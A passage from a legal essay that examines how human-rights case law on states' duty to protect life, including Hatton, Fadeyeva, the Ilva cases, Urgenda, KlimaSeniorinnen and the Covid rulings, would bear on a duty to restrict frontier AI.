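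But Stoyanova also complains that judges can include or exclude any consideration when they assess reasonableness. A broad reading would make this worse, and it would give the most protection to the most profitable dangers. If two plants expose their neighbours to the same risk, and one earns €50 million a year while the other earns €1 million, the state would have a weaker duty to act against the first. Some of that difference may be justified, because society loses more when the first plant closes. But part of a dangerous plant's profit may come from omitting the precautions that its neighbours are asking for, and it would be perverse to count that part as a reason to let the plant continue.

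### Night flights at Heathrow

The European Court of Human Rights more often weighs economic losses when it assesses the fair balance under Article 8, the right to respect for private life and the home. That article allows a state to restrict the right for the "economic well-being of the country", among other purposes. Article 2 has no such clause. In *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), the Court explained that much the same balance applies whether residents complain that the state has interfered with their homes or that it has failed to regulate a private industry.

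In *Hatton*, residents near Heathrow Airport complained that night flights kept them awake. Under a scheme introduced in 1993, the British government gave airlines a noise quota, which they could use on a few noisy aircraft or a larger number of quiet ones. The government said that tighter restrictions would put British airlines at a competitive disadvantage, and that the thirteen to sixteen long-haul flights that typically arrived before dawn were an essential part of the country's air network. British Airways intervened to argue that banning or reducing night flights would cause "major and disproportionate damage" to its business.

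The residents initially won in 2001, before a seven-judge Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights. The Chamber said that "mere reference to the economic well-being of the country" was not enough to outweigh the rights of others, and it criticised the government for never having critically assessed how much night flights contributed to the economy. Judge Costa wrote in a separate opinion that the issues did not necessarily come down to macroeconomics or call for radical solutions. He named the country and the airlines separately when listing those whose well-being such solutions might compromise.

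The Grand Chamber reversed the result by twelve votes to five. It thought it reasonable to assume that night flights contributed "at least to a certain extent" to the economy, although it had no specific figures for the cost of ending them. It also found it "difficult, if not impossible" to separate the aviation industry's interests from the country's. The judges said the government did not need comprehensive data on every aspect, because a long series of studies and consultations had preceded the scheme. They did find a breach of the right to an effective remedy, by sixteen votes to one, because British courts at the time could not examine whether the scheme was a justified limit on the residents' rights.

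Hatton is the best authority for counting an industry's losses, but the Grand Chamber made it too easy to treat those losses as the country's. According to the airlines, a typical daily night flight brought in between £70 million and £175 million a year and made a profit of up to £15 million. Sixteen such flights could bring in up to £2.8 billion a year, but at most £240 million of that would be profit. An airline that cancels a flight saves fuel and wages, so its loss would be closer to the profit than to the revenue. The country would lose even less if some passengers took daytime flights, though the government said that the airports were nearly full by day. The judges did not have to settle these questions, since they asked only whether the government had gone beyond its margin of appreciation.

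*Hatton* has limited application to a danger that threatens a whole country. The harm in that case was lost sleep, and the government's research suggested that only 2 to 3 per cent of people were particularly sensitive to the noise. The Court also noted that those people could move without financial loss, because the noise had not lowered house prices. People could not escape a danger to the whole country by moving house.

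### A steel town in Russia

Two years later Russia relied on similar arguments in *Fadeyeva v. Russia* (2005) and lost. Ms Fadeyeva lived in Cherepovets, near the Severstal steel plant, which the state had built and then privatised in 1993. Her flat was in a buffer zone where Russian law banned housing because of the pollution. For years the air near her home contained three to six times the safe level of formaldehyde. She wanted the authorities to rehouse her, but they only put her on the general waiting list.

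Russia argued that giving Ms Fadeyeva a flat at once would make other people with a legal claim to free housing wait longer, and that the plant supported the economy. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the plant's operation contributed to the economy of the Vologda region and "to that extent" served a legitimate aim. An economic loss can therefore count even if it affects only one region and arises from one company's business.

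The state still had to justify, with detailed and rigorous data, making a few people "bear a heavy burden on behalf of the rest of the community". The burden in that phrase is the resident's, not the government's. Russia mentioned studies but did not produce them, did not supply the plant's operating permit, and could not say which penalties it had imposed on the company. The judges drew an adverse inference from these omissions. The plant had been due to reduce its emissions to a safe level by 1998, but by 2004 the deadline had moved to 2015.

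*Hatton* and *Fadeyeva* seem to require different amounts of evidence from a government, probably because of what the residents suffered and whether they could escape it. Ms Fadeyeva lived on a state pension and could hardly afford to move, and the pollution broke Russia's own standards, whereas nobody claimed that the Heathrow scheme was unlawful. The worse the harm to the people living with a danger, the more precisely a government should have to measure the economic benefit.

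The Court did not tell Russia to close the plant, and it said that requiring free housing would go too far. It left Russia to choose between helping residents move and reducing the pollution. Russia lost because it had done neither effectively, so the judges did not have to decide how large an economic loss it should have accepted.

Spain lost a similar argument in *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994), about a waste-treatment plant that operated without a licence near a family's home. Judge Kovler (2005), in *Case of Fadeyeva v. Russia*, recalled that the Court in *López Ostra* had weighed the town's economic well-being and found that Spain had not struck a fair balance.

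### The Ilva steelworks

The economic stakes were higher in Taranto, a port in southern Italy. Bellezit, a legal scholar at the University of Strasbourg, describes the Ilva plant there as the largest steelworks complex in Europe as of 2019, with about 11,000 workers. Scientists had been reporting on its pollution since the 1970s. A 2012 study found a causal link between carcinogens from the plant and lung tumours and heart disease among residents, and a 2016 study linked its emissions to higher mortality.

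The Italian government repeatedly passed emergency "salva-Ilva" (save Ilva) decrees to keep the Ilva steelworks running after judicial authorities had found grave risks to health. It also gave the plant's temporary administrator and its future buyer immunity from administrative and criminal penalties. The deadline for carrying out an environmental plan approved in 2014 slipped to August 2023. In *Cordella and Others v. Italy* (2019), a case brought by 180 people, the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found breaches of Article 8 and of the right to an effective remedy (European Court of Human Rights, *The Italian authorities failed to protect the applicants*, 2019).

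*Arrêt Cordella et autres c. Italie* (2019), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, weighs the residents' interest in avoiding serious pollution against the interest of society as a whole. It holds that Italy failed to strike a fair balance, so production did not excuse the pollution. The judgment contains no estimate of what a shutdown would have cost in wages or output. Some applicants wanted an immediate halt to the six most polluting sections of the plant. The Court declined to order one because the choice of measures belonged to Italy, under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, the body of government representatives that oversees compliance with judgments. But it called the clean-up urgent and told Italy to carry out its environmental plan as quickly as possible.

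The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law and is separate from the European Court of Human Rights, went further. Residents had asked the Milan District Court for an injunction against all or part of the steelworks, and the Milan judges referred questions about an EU directive on industrial emissions (EU Law Analysis, a legal blog). In June 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that Italy must suspend the plant's operation if it presents serious and significant threats to the environment and human health (summarised in its *The operation of the Ilva steelworks must be suspended if it poses…*, 2024). It left the Milan court to decide whether the plant presents such threats. Bellezit adds that Italy may not keep extending the deadline for compliance once it knows of serious risks.

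That rule has no exception for jobs, although Reuters' *Italy must not ignore Ilva steel plant health risks, European court rules* calls the plant a major employer in southern Italy. This is because the directive, as quoted in an opinion for the Court of Justice of the European Union, provides that operation "shall be suspended" where a breach of the permit poses an immediate danger to health, until the operator complies again. Europe's legislators had already put health before production in such cases, so the judges did not need to weigh the losses themselves.

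The Luxembourg ruling is therefore weak evidence about what the right to life requires without such legislation. The judges did interpret the directive in light of the articles on health and the environment in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised them, drew a closer link to human rights law in her opinion, which did not bind them. According to IEU Monitoring's summary, she reasoned from the Strasbourg court's findings on Ilva that pollution that violates fundamental rights by damaging health cannot be tolerated.

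### The companies' right to property

Companies can also bring their own claims for their losses. Article 1 of Protocol No. 1 to the Convention protects the property of companies as well as individuals, but lets states act in the general interest to control how owners use it.

The right to property gives owners little protection against safety rules. In *Fadeyeva* the Court recalled *Fredin v. Sweden* (1991), in which Sweden had revoked a gravel extraction licence to conserve nature. The owner could no longer extract gravel under the licence, yet the Court held that the interference was not inappropriate or disproportionate. It confirmed its approach later that year in *Pine Valley Developments Ltd and Others v. Ireland*, and it has generally given states a wide margin in protecting the environment.

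A state that declined to restrict frontier AI would therefore struggle to argue that developers' property rights prevented it from acting. If a state may revoke a gravel extraction licence to protect a landscape, it can probably require AI developers to hold a licence in order to protect lives. But the power to restrict does not oblige a state to use it, and the wide margin of appreciation that would help a government defend restrictions would also help it defend a decision not to impose any.

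If the right to property obliged a state to compensate developers for their losses, those private losses would become a public expense and would count as a burden even on the narrow reading. Developers would have a stronger claim to compensation if the state took away their models than if it required tests before release. The burden a government can plead therefore depends partly on how it designs the restriction.

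### Jobs, medicines and competing rights

Stoyanova separates general interests, such as prosperity, from interests that are themselves the basis of human rights. When a measure that protects one person would harm another person's human right, she argues, the two claims start with equal weight. When it would harm only a general interest, the applicant's right has some priority, because human rights exist partly to limit what the state may do to individuals for everyone else's benefit. In 1968, in a case about the languages used in Belgian schools, the Court similarly required a just balance that attached "particular importance" to rights.

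She calls the harm that a state causes through its own protective measures "attendant harm". School closures in the pandemic, for example, may have protected life by slowing the disease, but they also restricted private life and gave the authorities fewer chances to notice child abuse at home. In an extreme case attendant harm rules a measure out altogether, which lost profits cannot do. In 2006 the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the authorities to shoot down a passenger aircraft to save people on the ground, because the law treated the passengers as objects to sacrifice.

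Stoyanova admits that the line between the two kinds of interest is often unclear, because prosperity and public safety are made up of benefits to individuals. She suggests asking how identifiable the affected people are and whether the harm to them is concrete or speculative.

These questions do not settle the matter for lost jobs. The 11,000 workers at Taranto were identifiable, and a closure would have hurt them immediately. But the Convention contains no right to work, so on Stoyanova's distinction their wages would mainly count as part of the country's economic well-being. A government might reply that the Court reads "the rights of others" in Article 8 to cover more than Convention rights, so the phrase could include a right to work under a national constitution. Even so, a job seldom weighs as much as a life, and a state can compensate or retrain workers who lose their jobs. The case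 is weaker still for jobs that companies would have created without an AI restriction, because nobody knows who would have held them.

The result is nearly the reverse for medical benefits. Suppose a cap on computing power delays a cancer drug by five years. The interest at stake is life, the most important in the Convention, but nobody can identify the patients or be sure the drug would have worked. On Stoyanova's approach, this looks like a speculative general interest.

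A hospital tool already in use is different. Suppose doctors use an AI model to check 40,000 scans a year and find twenty cancers they would otherwise have missed. Nobody knows beforehand which twenty patients will benefit, but a state that bans the model knows roughly how many people it will harm. Those patients' right to life should count fully against the ban. But a government could avoid most of this harm by exempting the tool, so the loss should weigh only against a restriction that cannot be written more narrowly.

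The same test has to apply to people who ask a state to restrict AI, who may also be unable to name the victims or prove that the harm will occur. A court that disregarded undiscovered drugs as speculative but gave full weight to an equally uncertain catastrophe would apply the test to only one party. It could still prefer the restriction if the evidence of danger were better or the possible harm much greater.

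### Which reading the cases favour

The narrow reading is the better-supported interpretation of the words in *Osman*. In the right-to-life cases discussed so far, the Court never excused a state because a private company would have lost money. That support is not very firm. Public bodies ran most of the dangerous operations in those cases, and the missing precautions were usually cheap, so the judges had little need to decide whether private losses count.

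Applicants would gain less from winning this point than the wording suggests, because a court that excluded private losses from the burden limit could still consider them when deciding what was reasonable. The judges are used to weighing such losses under Article 8. It is uncertain whether they would give an industry's losses as much weight under Article 2, since that article has no clause on economic well-being and the harm is death rather than noise or polluted air.

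The route does affect what a government has to show. If it relies on the fair balance, it should have to explain how a company's loss harms the wider economy, and *Fadeyeva* suggests that it needs detailed figures when other people face serious danger. A government that pleaded only AI developers' losses, and no strain on its own staff or budget, would be asking the Court to extend the burden limit beyond any of these cases.

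## What have courts required when protection disrupts a whole economy?

Climate cases are closer than any police or rubbish-tip case to a claim that a state must restrict a whole technology, because cutting emissions affects power stations, factories, farms, traffic and home heating at once. When a court ordered the Dutch government to cut greenhouse gas emissions, the government argued, among other things, that Dutch businesses would fall behind foreign rivals. The judges rejected this argument because the government had hardly explained it. The other precedent is Covid-19, when governments shut down much of their economies to save lives.

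### The Urgenda order

In 2015 the Hague District Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. Urgenda, a Dutch foundation, had asked for a cut of 40 per cent, or at least 25. The government appealed twice, but the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld the order with a year left to comply. It based the order on the right to life in Article 2 and the right to private and family life in Article 8.

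The government accepted that the world had to limit warming to 2°C or even 1.5°C and that the Netherlands had to help, but the parties disagreed about how fast. Until 2011 the Dutch target for 2020 had been a 30 per cent cut. The government then relied on a 20 per cent target for the European Union as a whole and planned to catch up later, with cuts of 49 per cent by 2030 and 95 per cent by 2050. For every 100 tonnes emitted in 1990, the order allowed 75 tonnes instead of the 80 allowed under a 20 per cent cut. This reduction of one-sixteenth was demanding on a short deadline, but far from a shutdown.

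The government also argued that climate change was too general a danger to fall under Articles 2 and 8. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands replied that "immediate" in "real and immediate risk" means that the danger directly threatens the people concerned, not that the harm will happen soon. It pointed to *Öneryıldız*, where gas could have exploded at any time for years, and to a Turkish pollution case in which the harm might have appeared only after twenty to fifty years. It also held that the two articles can protect a whole population, so Urgenda did not have to name future victims.

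The figure of 25 per cent came from climate science and diplomacy. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a scenario with a good chance of keeping warming below 2°C, in which developed countries cut their emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020. Climate conferences repeated that range year after year. None of these statements bound the Netherlands, but the judges, like the European Court of Human Rights, treated such broad agreement as relevant to what the Convention requires. They said courts may derive a duty this way only in clear-cut cases, and approved an order at the bottom of the range.

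The Netherlands could still have shown that a slower start was a responsible choice. But it did not say which measures it would take after 2020 or why they would be enough. It said only that there "are certainly possibilities".

### The Dutch plea of burden

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands accepted the burden limit but held that the government had not adequately shown that the burden would be impossible or disproportionate. The state therefore had to produce the evidence.

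The government argued that little time remained before the end of 2020. The courts answered that the order had been in force since 2015 and that the government had known of the problem for much longer, having itself once planned a 30 per cent cut. The government also argued that the cut would make Dutch companies less competitive internationally. The courts noted that other EU countries had much stricter climate policies and that the government had not developed the argument. The government had also warned that companies might move production abroad, but it gave no evidence that they would. At first instance, it had not argued that a cut of 25 to 40 per cent would be an undue burden.

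Urgenda had named the measure, so it was fair to expect the government to provide the figures. The judges did not say whether companies' losses count as a burden on the authorities, because the evidence for those losses was too weak to affect the decision.

*Urgenda* gives less guidance on how much economic loss would be too much. No court in the case had a serious estimate of the cost, and the Supreme Court reviewed only whether the appeal judges had applied the law correctly and given understandable reasons. If a government presented detailed figures for lost jobs and higher energy bills, judges would have to decide a question that the Dutch courts could avoid.

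The answer about time matters more for other dangers. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so any limit on warming implies a fixed total that the world can still emit, called the carbon budget. Suppose a country has 100 units left and emits 10 a year. If it starts now, it can cut its emissions to zero in equal yearly steps over twenty years. If it waits five years, it will have used half the budget and must make the same cut in ten. Delay therefore makes the burden heavier and, as with the neglected planning rules in Vladivostok, should not strengthen the state's defence.

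The government's last argument was that judges had no authority to order Parliament to legislate. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands agreed that a court may not dictate a law's content. But it held that a court may order the state to reach a result, even one that will probably need new laws, as long as the state can choose those laws. The judges expressed no preference among measures such as closing coal plants, taxing fuel or limiting livestock.

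### Strict on aims, lenient on means

The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women and four individuals complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which brings heatwaves that are especially dangerous to older women. The Grand Chamber rejected the individuals' complaints because none had shown a sufficiently pressing need for personal protection, but it allowed the association to bring the case. It found a breach of Article 8 by sixteen votes to one. It left open whether Article 2 applied, which it thought "more questionable", but said that the principles under the two articles are largely the same.

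In its judgment, the Court repeats the burden limit and then divides the margin of appreciation in two. States have a wide margin in choosing means, such as taxes or building rules, but a reduced margin in deciding whether to commit to fighting climate change and in setting the aims. The Court justified the reduced margin by the grave and possibly irreversible danger, states' earlier acceptance of the goal of carbon neutrality, and their poor record over several decades.

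This division limits what a government can do with a plea of cost. It can reject an expensive policy in favour of a cheaper one that meets the target. It has much less freedom to save money by choosing a weak target. The Court expects each state to:

- set a date for carbon neutrality and a carbon budget, or some equivalent figure, for the period until then;
- set interim targets capable of reaching that goal;
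- show whether it is meeting them;
- keep them up to date with the best evidence;
- act in good time and consistently.

The first two items are the hard core, although the Court assesses the whole, and one shortcoming does not necessarily amount to a breach.

Swiss law required a 20 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, a target the government itself had considered insufficient in 2009, and the average cut over 2013 to 2020 was only about 11 per cent. In 2021 voters rejected a law that aimed for a 50 per cent cut by 2030. Parliament filled part of the gap with a small annual reduction until 2024, but a later law set targets only from 2031, so nothing covered 2025 to 2030. The government argued that voters had objected to the means, not the goal. The Court replied that the gap remained, regardless of how a state organises its legislative process.

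Switzerland had never calculated a carbon budget and argued that there was no established method for doing so, which is close to a plea of impossibility. The applicant association, however, had estimated that the country's planned emissions would use up its share by about 2034. The European Court of Human Rights did not adopt that figure, but it was convinced by the reasoning of the German Federal Constitutional Court, which had already rejected the claim that nobody can determine a national budget. The European Court doubted that a state could regulate emissions effectively without quantifying them in some way.

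In the Swiss climate case, the Court restated the burden limit but never used it to reduce Switzerland's obligations, and it did not ask what the targets would cost. One reason is that Switzerland was missing laws and calculations, which cost little to produce, while the expensive decisions remained with the Swiss. The other is that the Court also considered the burden that inaction would create. It wanted immediate action and interim goals to avoid "a disproportionate burden on future generations". The word "disproportionate" had protected the police from excessive demands in *Osman*, but here it also described what present governments might do to people who cannot yet vote.

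Judge Eicke, the only dissenter on Article 8, thought the majority had gone beyond the permissible limits of interpreting the Convention. His objection has some force, since the Convention says nothing about carbon budgets and the Court took its list of requirements largely from climate agreements it has no power to enforce. But a duty to have suitable regulations would mean little if a state could comply by passing a law with no emissions figures for the years that matter most.

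### "A drop in the ocean"

Switzerland and the Netherlands both argued that their emissions were too small to matter. If the Netherlands stopped emitting tomorrow, the climate would barely change, and people in Amsterdam would face almost the same floods. A claim against either state fails a simple test of causation, because the harm would have happened anyway.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands rejected the defence that a country's share of global emissions is small. It reasoned that almost every country could use this defence, leaving nobody answerable for the total, and that "no reduction is negligible" because every tonne uses up part of the carbon budget. The appeal court had also rejected a more technical version of the argument. The European Union caps emissions from large installations and lets companies trade permits, so permits that Dutch firms do not use may allow more emissions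 elsewhere. The appeal court rejected this argument because other member states had their own duties and one could not simply assume they would do less.

The European Court of Human Rights relied on its usual test of causation. An applicant need only show that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", not that the harm would have been avoided if the state had acted. The Court added that each state has its own share of responsibility, which depends on its capabilities and not on what other states do. It drew this from the UN climate convention, under which richer countries with more responsibility for the problem must do more.

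Governments are likely to make the same argument about frontier AI. A state that hosts a developer may say that a foreign rival will train the same model anyway, and a state that hosts none may say that its laws would have no effect. The climate judgments only partly rebut these arguments, because their reasoning depends on two features that AI may lack.

Each tonne of greenhouse gas that the Netherlands does not emit slightly reduces the harm from climate change, whatever China does. One state's restriction on AI may not reduce the danger in the same way. If a state stops a company from training a dangerous model and a foreign company trains an equally dangerous one six months later, the first state may have gained only six months. The restriction could still pass the test of a "real prospect" of mitigating the harm if somebody uses the time to develop safeguards, but an applicant would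 have to explain how that would happen.

The climate courts also had a treaty that set out how to divide the work among states, but no comparable agreement exists for restricting AI. Without one, judges would have to decide a state's fair share themselves, and the Dutch Supreme Court thought they should do so only when international agreement is very clear.

The argument from smallness is much weaker, however, for a state that hosts several leading developers. Nearly two hundred countries emit carbon dioxide, but only a few have companies that train the most capable models. If five companies lead the field and two are in one country, that country has jurisdiction over 40 per cent of them. It could still warn that companies might move abroad, as the Dutch government did, but it would need evidence.

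### Oil licences in the Barents Sea

In 2016 Norway issued ten licences to explore for oil and gas. Young activists and two environmental organisations objected that the authorities had not properly assessed how burning the oil and gas would affect the climate. Norway's Supreme Court upheld the licences in 2020, finding that possible future emissions did not pose an immediate risk within the meaning of Article 8 (PILA, *ECtHR Declares Norway's 2016 Petroleum Licensing Decision did not violate Convention*, 2025). The European Court of Human Rights later unanimously found no breach of that article (Heri and Jamali, *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg*, 2025).

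*Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (European Court of Human Rights, 2025) records that petroleum was Norway's largest industry and that extraction alone produced about 24 per cent of the country's own emissions in 2024. The case concerned procedure, so the judges did not have to decide whether Norway had to leave oil in the ground.

Before a state authorises an activity that may cause serious harm to the climate, it must carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive environmental impact assessment, in good faith and on the best available science. Before Norway's Parliament opened part of the area in 2013, independent researchers and consultants had prepared twenty-four studies, and the public had commented on them. But the report did not distinguish between burning the petroleum in Norway and burning it abroad, and the authorities postponed assessing emissions from exported oil and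 gas until a company applies for permission to start production. The Court called the licensing process "not fully comprehensive" but accepted the postponement, because the authorities could still make a full assessment at that final stage and affected people could challenge the result.

An impact assessment is a small burden compared with the value of an oil field. The judgment is therefore much more useful for arguing that a state must examine a dangerous project than for arguing that it must refuse one. The judgment also has a practical drawback, because by the time a company applies to start production, it has paid for exploration and probably hired people, so a refusal costs more than it would have at the start.

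Norwegian officials estimated that a new area takes ten to fifteen years to start producing, which leaves plenty of time for a second assessment. An AI company, however, may release a model within months of training it. Some dangers could also arise during training or internal use, and an assessment just before release would come too late for those. A court that applied the Norwegian judgment to frontier AI would have good reason to require the assessment earlier.

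### Capacity and the Bonaire case

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, gave an advisory opinion on climate change. The opinion does not bind states as a judgment would, but national judges take it seriously. It holds that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. Under this standard, a state is judged on whether it took the measures that can reasonably be expected, not on whether the harm occurred. The court called the standard stringent because the threat is so serious.

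How much diligence a state owes depends partly on its means. Like the burden limit, this can excuse a poor country from doing what a rich one must, but the International Court warned that limited means do not justify undue delay or a general exemption. Greater capacity also raises the standard, whereas the burden limit, as Strasbourg judges state it, only reduces what a state owes. A wealthy state with skilled regulators would therefore find it harder to argue under the International Court's approach that a measure is too burdensome.

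On 28 January 2026, the Hague District Court ruled in a case about Bonaire, a small Dutch island in the Caribbean. Greenpeace Netherlands argued that the state was failing to protect the islanders from climate change. *The Hague District Court orders the State of the Netherlands to adopt…*, by the claimants' lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira, describes the case as the first climate case to apply the International Court's opinion. It summarises the opinion as requiring climate plans of maximum ambition that take account of past emissions and prosperity.

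Greenpeace won on both cutting emissions and protecting the island. Clifford Chance's *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights of…* (2026) reports breaches of Article 8 and of the ban on discrimination in Article 14. The court found discrimination because the state had treated the islanders differently from people in the European Netherlands when planning protection against the effects of climate change. In a passage quoted in ELAW's *Trailblazing Bonaire Climate Case*, the court also criticised the state for not informing the islanders adequately or involving them in decisions.

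The court ordered the Netherlands to put absolute emission targets for its whole economy into law, with interim targets up to 2050. Absolute targets limit total emissions rather than, for example, emissions per unit of output. According to Houthoff's *The Hague District Court orders the Dutch State to adopt stricter emission…* (2026), the court made the order because the state's current policy falls below internationally agreed minimum standards, and the state has eighteen months to comply. It must also have a plan in operation by 2030 to protect Bonaire from the effects of climate change.

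Unlike the *Urgenda* judges, the District Court prescribed no percentage. Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026) calls the remedy "procedural and dialogue-oriented" and notes that the judges acknowledged the contested political context. The lack of a percentage gives the government more room but makes the order harder to enforce. In 2021 anyone could check whether emissions had fallen by 25 per cent, but it may take another lawsuit to settle whether a target is ambitious enough. The judgment carries less authority than *Urgenda* because it comes from a court of first instance. Islanders threatened by the sea are also easier to identify than the future victims of an uncertain technology.

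### What Covid-19 rulings allowed and required

The Netherlands roughly met the *Urgenda* target in 2020, partly because the pandemic reduced traffic and industrial activity. That year's lockdowns also showed that governments can halt much of an economy within days if they think enough lives are at stake. A state would find it hard to argue after 2020 that temporarily closing one industry is impossible.

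Most Covid-19 complaints in Strasbourg came from people who thought governments had done too much, so the rulings on them do not settle whether a state must impose restrictions to protect life. In *Terheş v. Romania* (2021), a politician complained that a 52-day lockdown had deprived him of his liberty. The Court declared the complaint inadmissible because he could leave home for listed reasons and the restrictions were not severe enough to count as detention. In a 2024 judgment, it held that Spain had not violated a trade union's freedom of assembly by banning its demonstration on 1 May 2020.

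In 2022 a Chamber held that Switzerland had breached a Geneva trade union association's freedom of assembly through a long general ban on public events. The Grand Chamber reversed the outcome in 2023 because the association had not first used the remedies available in Switzerland, so it did not decide whether the ban was proportionate.

A government could cite the Romanian and Spanish cases to defend a strict AI law against challenges from the companies it affects, but the cases do not support a claim that a government was obliged to pass such a law.

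The few people who complained that states had done too little were unsuccessful. In *Le Mailloux v. France* (2020), a man objected to the French authorities' handling of tests, preventive measures and treatment. The Court rejected his complaint because he was attacking the policy in general and had not shown how it affected him personally. In *Fenech v. Malta* (2022), a prisoner with one kidney complained that the prison had not protected him against infection. The Court found that Article 2 did not apply to his complaint, and that Malta had not breached the ban on inhuman treatment. It applied a version of the burden limit, under which precautions must be proportionate to the risk but must not burden a prison excessively, especially when the authorities have to react quickly to a new disease.

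The most instructive case is the English High Court's decision in *Gardner and Harris* (2022). In March 2020 the government wanted to free hospital beds, and hospitals discharged thousands of patients to care homes, many without a Covid test. Cathy Gardner and Fay Harris, whose fathers died in care homes that spring, challenged the policy. The court dismissed their Article 2 claim. It did not think the European Court of Human Rights had ever recognised an operational duty to protect a group as broad and undefined as elderly care-home residents from a pandemic, and English courts are reluctant to go further than the Strasbourg court.

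The women won instead under ordinary English public law. The High Court held that parts of the policy were unlawful because officials had not considered the risk that patients without symptoms might infect others. The government should have advised homes to keep such new arrivals apart from other residents for up to fourteen days where practicable. Tests were scarce, but this advice did not depend on them. As at the Ümraniye tip, the authorities lost because they had not taken a precaution that was within their means.

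*Gardner and Harris* is hard to reconcile with *Urgenda*, in which the Dutch judges let a whole population rely on Article 2. The kind of duty explains part of the difference. The English claimants argued for specific protective steps in the first weeks of a new disease, whereas Urgenda challenged a national policy on a danger the government had understood for years. Given the English court's caution, a claim about AI may do better if it relies on the framework duty, which does not require an immediate risk.

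### What an order about AI could contain

No court in these cases ordered a government to close an industry or ban a product. Courts ordered the Netherlands to meet an emissions target and later to write targets into law, found Switzerland at fault for not quantifying limits on its emissions, and told Norway what its assessments of petroleum projects must include. Governments still chose which costly measures to take. For frontier AI, the nearest equivalent would be an order to set a legal limit on acceptable risk, measure progress against it, and assess dangerous projects before they begin.

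A court could hardly set the limit for AI. In *Urgenda*, the judges could rely on a range of emissions cuts that scientists had calculated and governments had repeatedly endorsed, but no comparable range exists for AI. A judge who chose a cap on computing power or a maximum probability of disaster would be making the political choice that the Dutch Supreme Court said belongs to government and parliament. A court could more realistically order the state to set a target without choosing the target itself, as in the Bonaire case.

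A government might reply that nobody knows how to measure the risk. *KlimaSeniorinnen* only weakens that reply. The Court was able to reject Switzerland's plea because the association had produced an estimate and the IPCC had stressed the importance of carbon budgets. Emissions also have an agreed unit, the tonne. Experts disagree far more about how to estimate the chance that an AI system will cause mass deaths. Until they have a method that several states use, a court would have a stronger basis for requiring a government to publish its own reasoned assessment than for requiring a single number.

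The line between aims and means is also less clear for AI. A state can cut emissions by a quarter in dozens of ways, so judges can insist on the target and still leave it real choices. Suppose a court required the state to keep the yearly risk of a catastrophic AI accident below one in 100,000, and the only way to be confident of that was to stop training more capable models. The order would in effect require a halt, even though it set only a target. The judges could not give the climate courts' usual answer, that the government may choose cheaper means, and would have to decide whether the halt itself was a disproportionate burden.

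## Which version of the limit binds the states that host frontier AI?

The Strasbourg judgments on rubbish tips, steelworks and emissions do not bind the United States or China, which host most frontier AI developers, because neither country is a party to the European Convention. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The United Kingdom, home of Google DeepMind, and France, home of Mistral, are both parties, so their residents can use all the case law described so far. For the United States and China, both the duty to protect life and any limit on it have to come from another source.

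### What the United States and China have accepted

The United States is a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty whose Article 6 protects the right to life in nearly the same words as Article 2 of the European Convention. It signed the Covenant on 5 October 1977 but did not ratify it until 1992. Before ratification, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations recommended approval with five reservations, five understandings, four declarations and a proviso (*U.S. Senate Executive Report 102-23*, 1992). The White House (1992) said that ratification emphasized the country's commitment to the Covenant's principles "at home and abroad".

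None of the American *Reservations and Declarations* exempts the United States from protecting people against private threats to life. The reservation about Article 6 concerns the death penalty, which the United States wanted to keep even for crimes committed by people under eighteen. Eleven European states objected to this reservation. The first declaration, which matters more here, says that Articles 1 to 27 of the Covenant are "not self-executing", meaning that American judges cannot apply them unless Congress has passed a law to carry them out. The declaration does not release the United States from its duties towards other states, and the Netherlands stated that it did not alter the Covenant's legal effect.

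Another of the conditions leaves state and local governments to carry out the Covenant in the areas they control. The federal government could cite it to argue that AI safety is a matter for California, but that would be a poor excuse because the developers sell their products nationwide and Congress can regulate trade between the states.

In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process does not generally oblige the authorities to protect people from private violence. US constitutional law therefore has no equivalent of the *Osman* duty to which a burden limit could apply.

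China signed the Covenant on 5 October 1998 but has not ratified it, so it is not bound by the treaty's specific provisions, as Human Rights in China's *UN Treaty Bodies and China* explains. Such a state need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and a failure to license AI developers would hardly do that. The Covenant does apply in Hong Kong and Macao.

By mid-2014 China had joined six other UN human rights treaties, including the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 6 of that convention recognises every child's right to life and obliges states to ensure children's survival and development "to the maximum extent possible". An AI system that could cause mass deaths would threaten children too, so Article 6 probably provides the best treaty argument against China. Its wording excuses states from doing what is impossible but, unlike the *Osman*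 formula, does not mention disproportionate burdens. China would no doubt reply that what is possible depends on its other needs.

Customary international law, which grows out of what states consistently do and accept as law, binds even states that have not ratified a treaty. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, in *General Comment No. 3* (2015), describes the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life as part of customary law, binding on every state at all times. According to Just Security, an online law journal, the United States denies that the Covenant applies to its conduct abroad but accepts that customary human rights law does. But the customary rule is clearest as a ban on killing. Whether custom also obliges a state to restrain private companies is much less certain, and the nearest support is the due diligence that the International Court of Justice requires against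 climate harm.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and that the right to life therefore obliges states to regulate AI that might destroy humanity, even though scientists disagree about the danger. General principles do not depend on ratification, so on this argument China's failure to ratify would matter less. The weak point is the principle's legal status, since they acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact contours. A duty to take precautions also does not by itself determine how much a state must spend on them.

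### Four wordings

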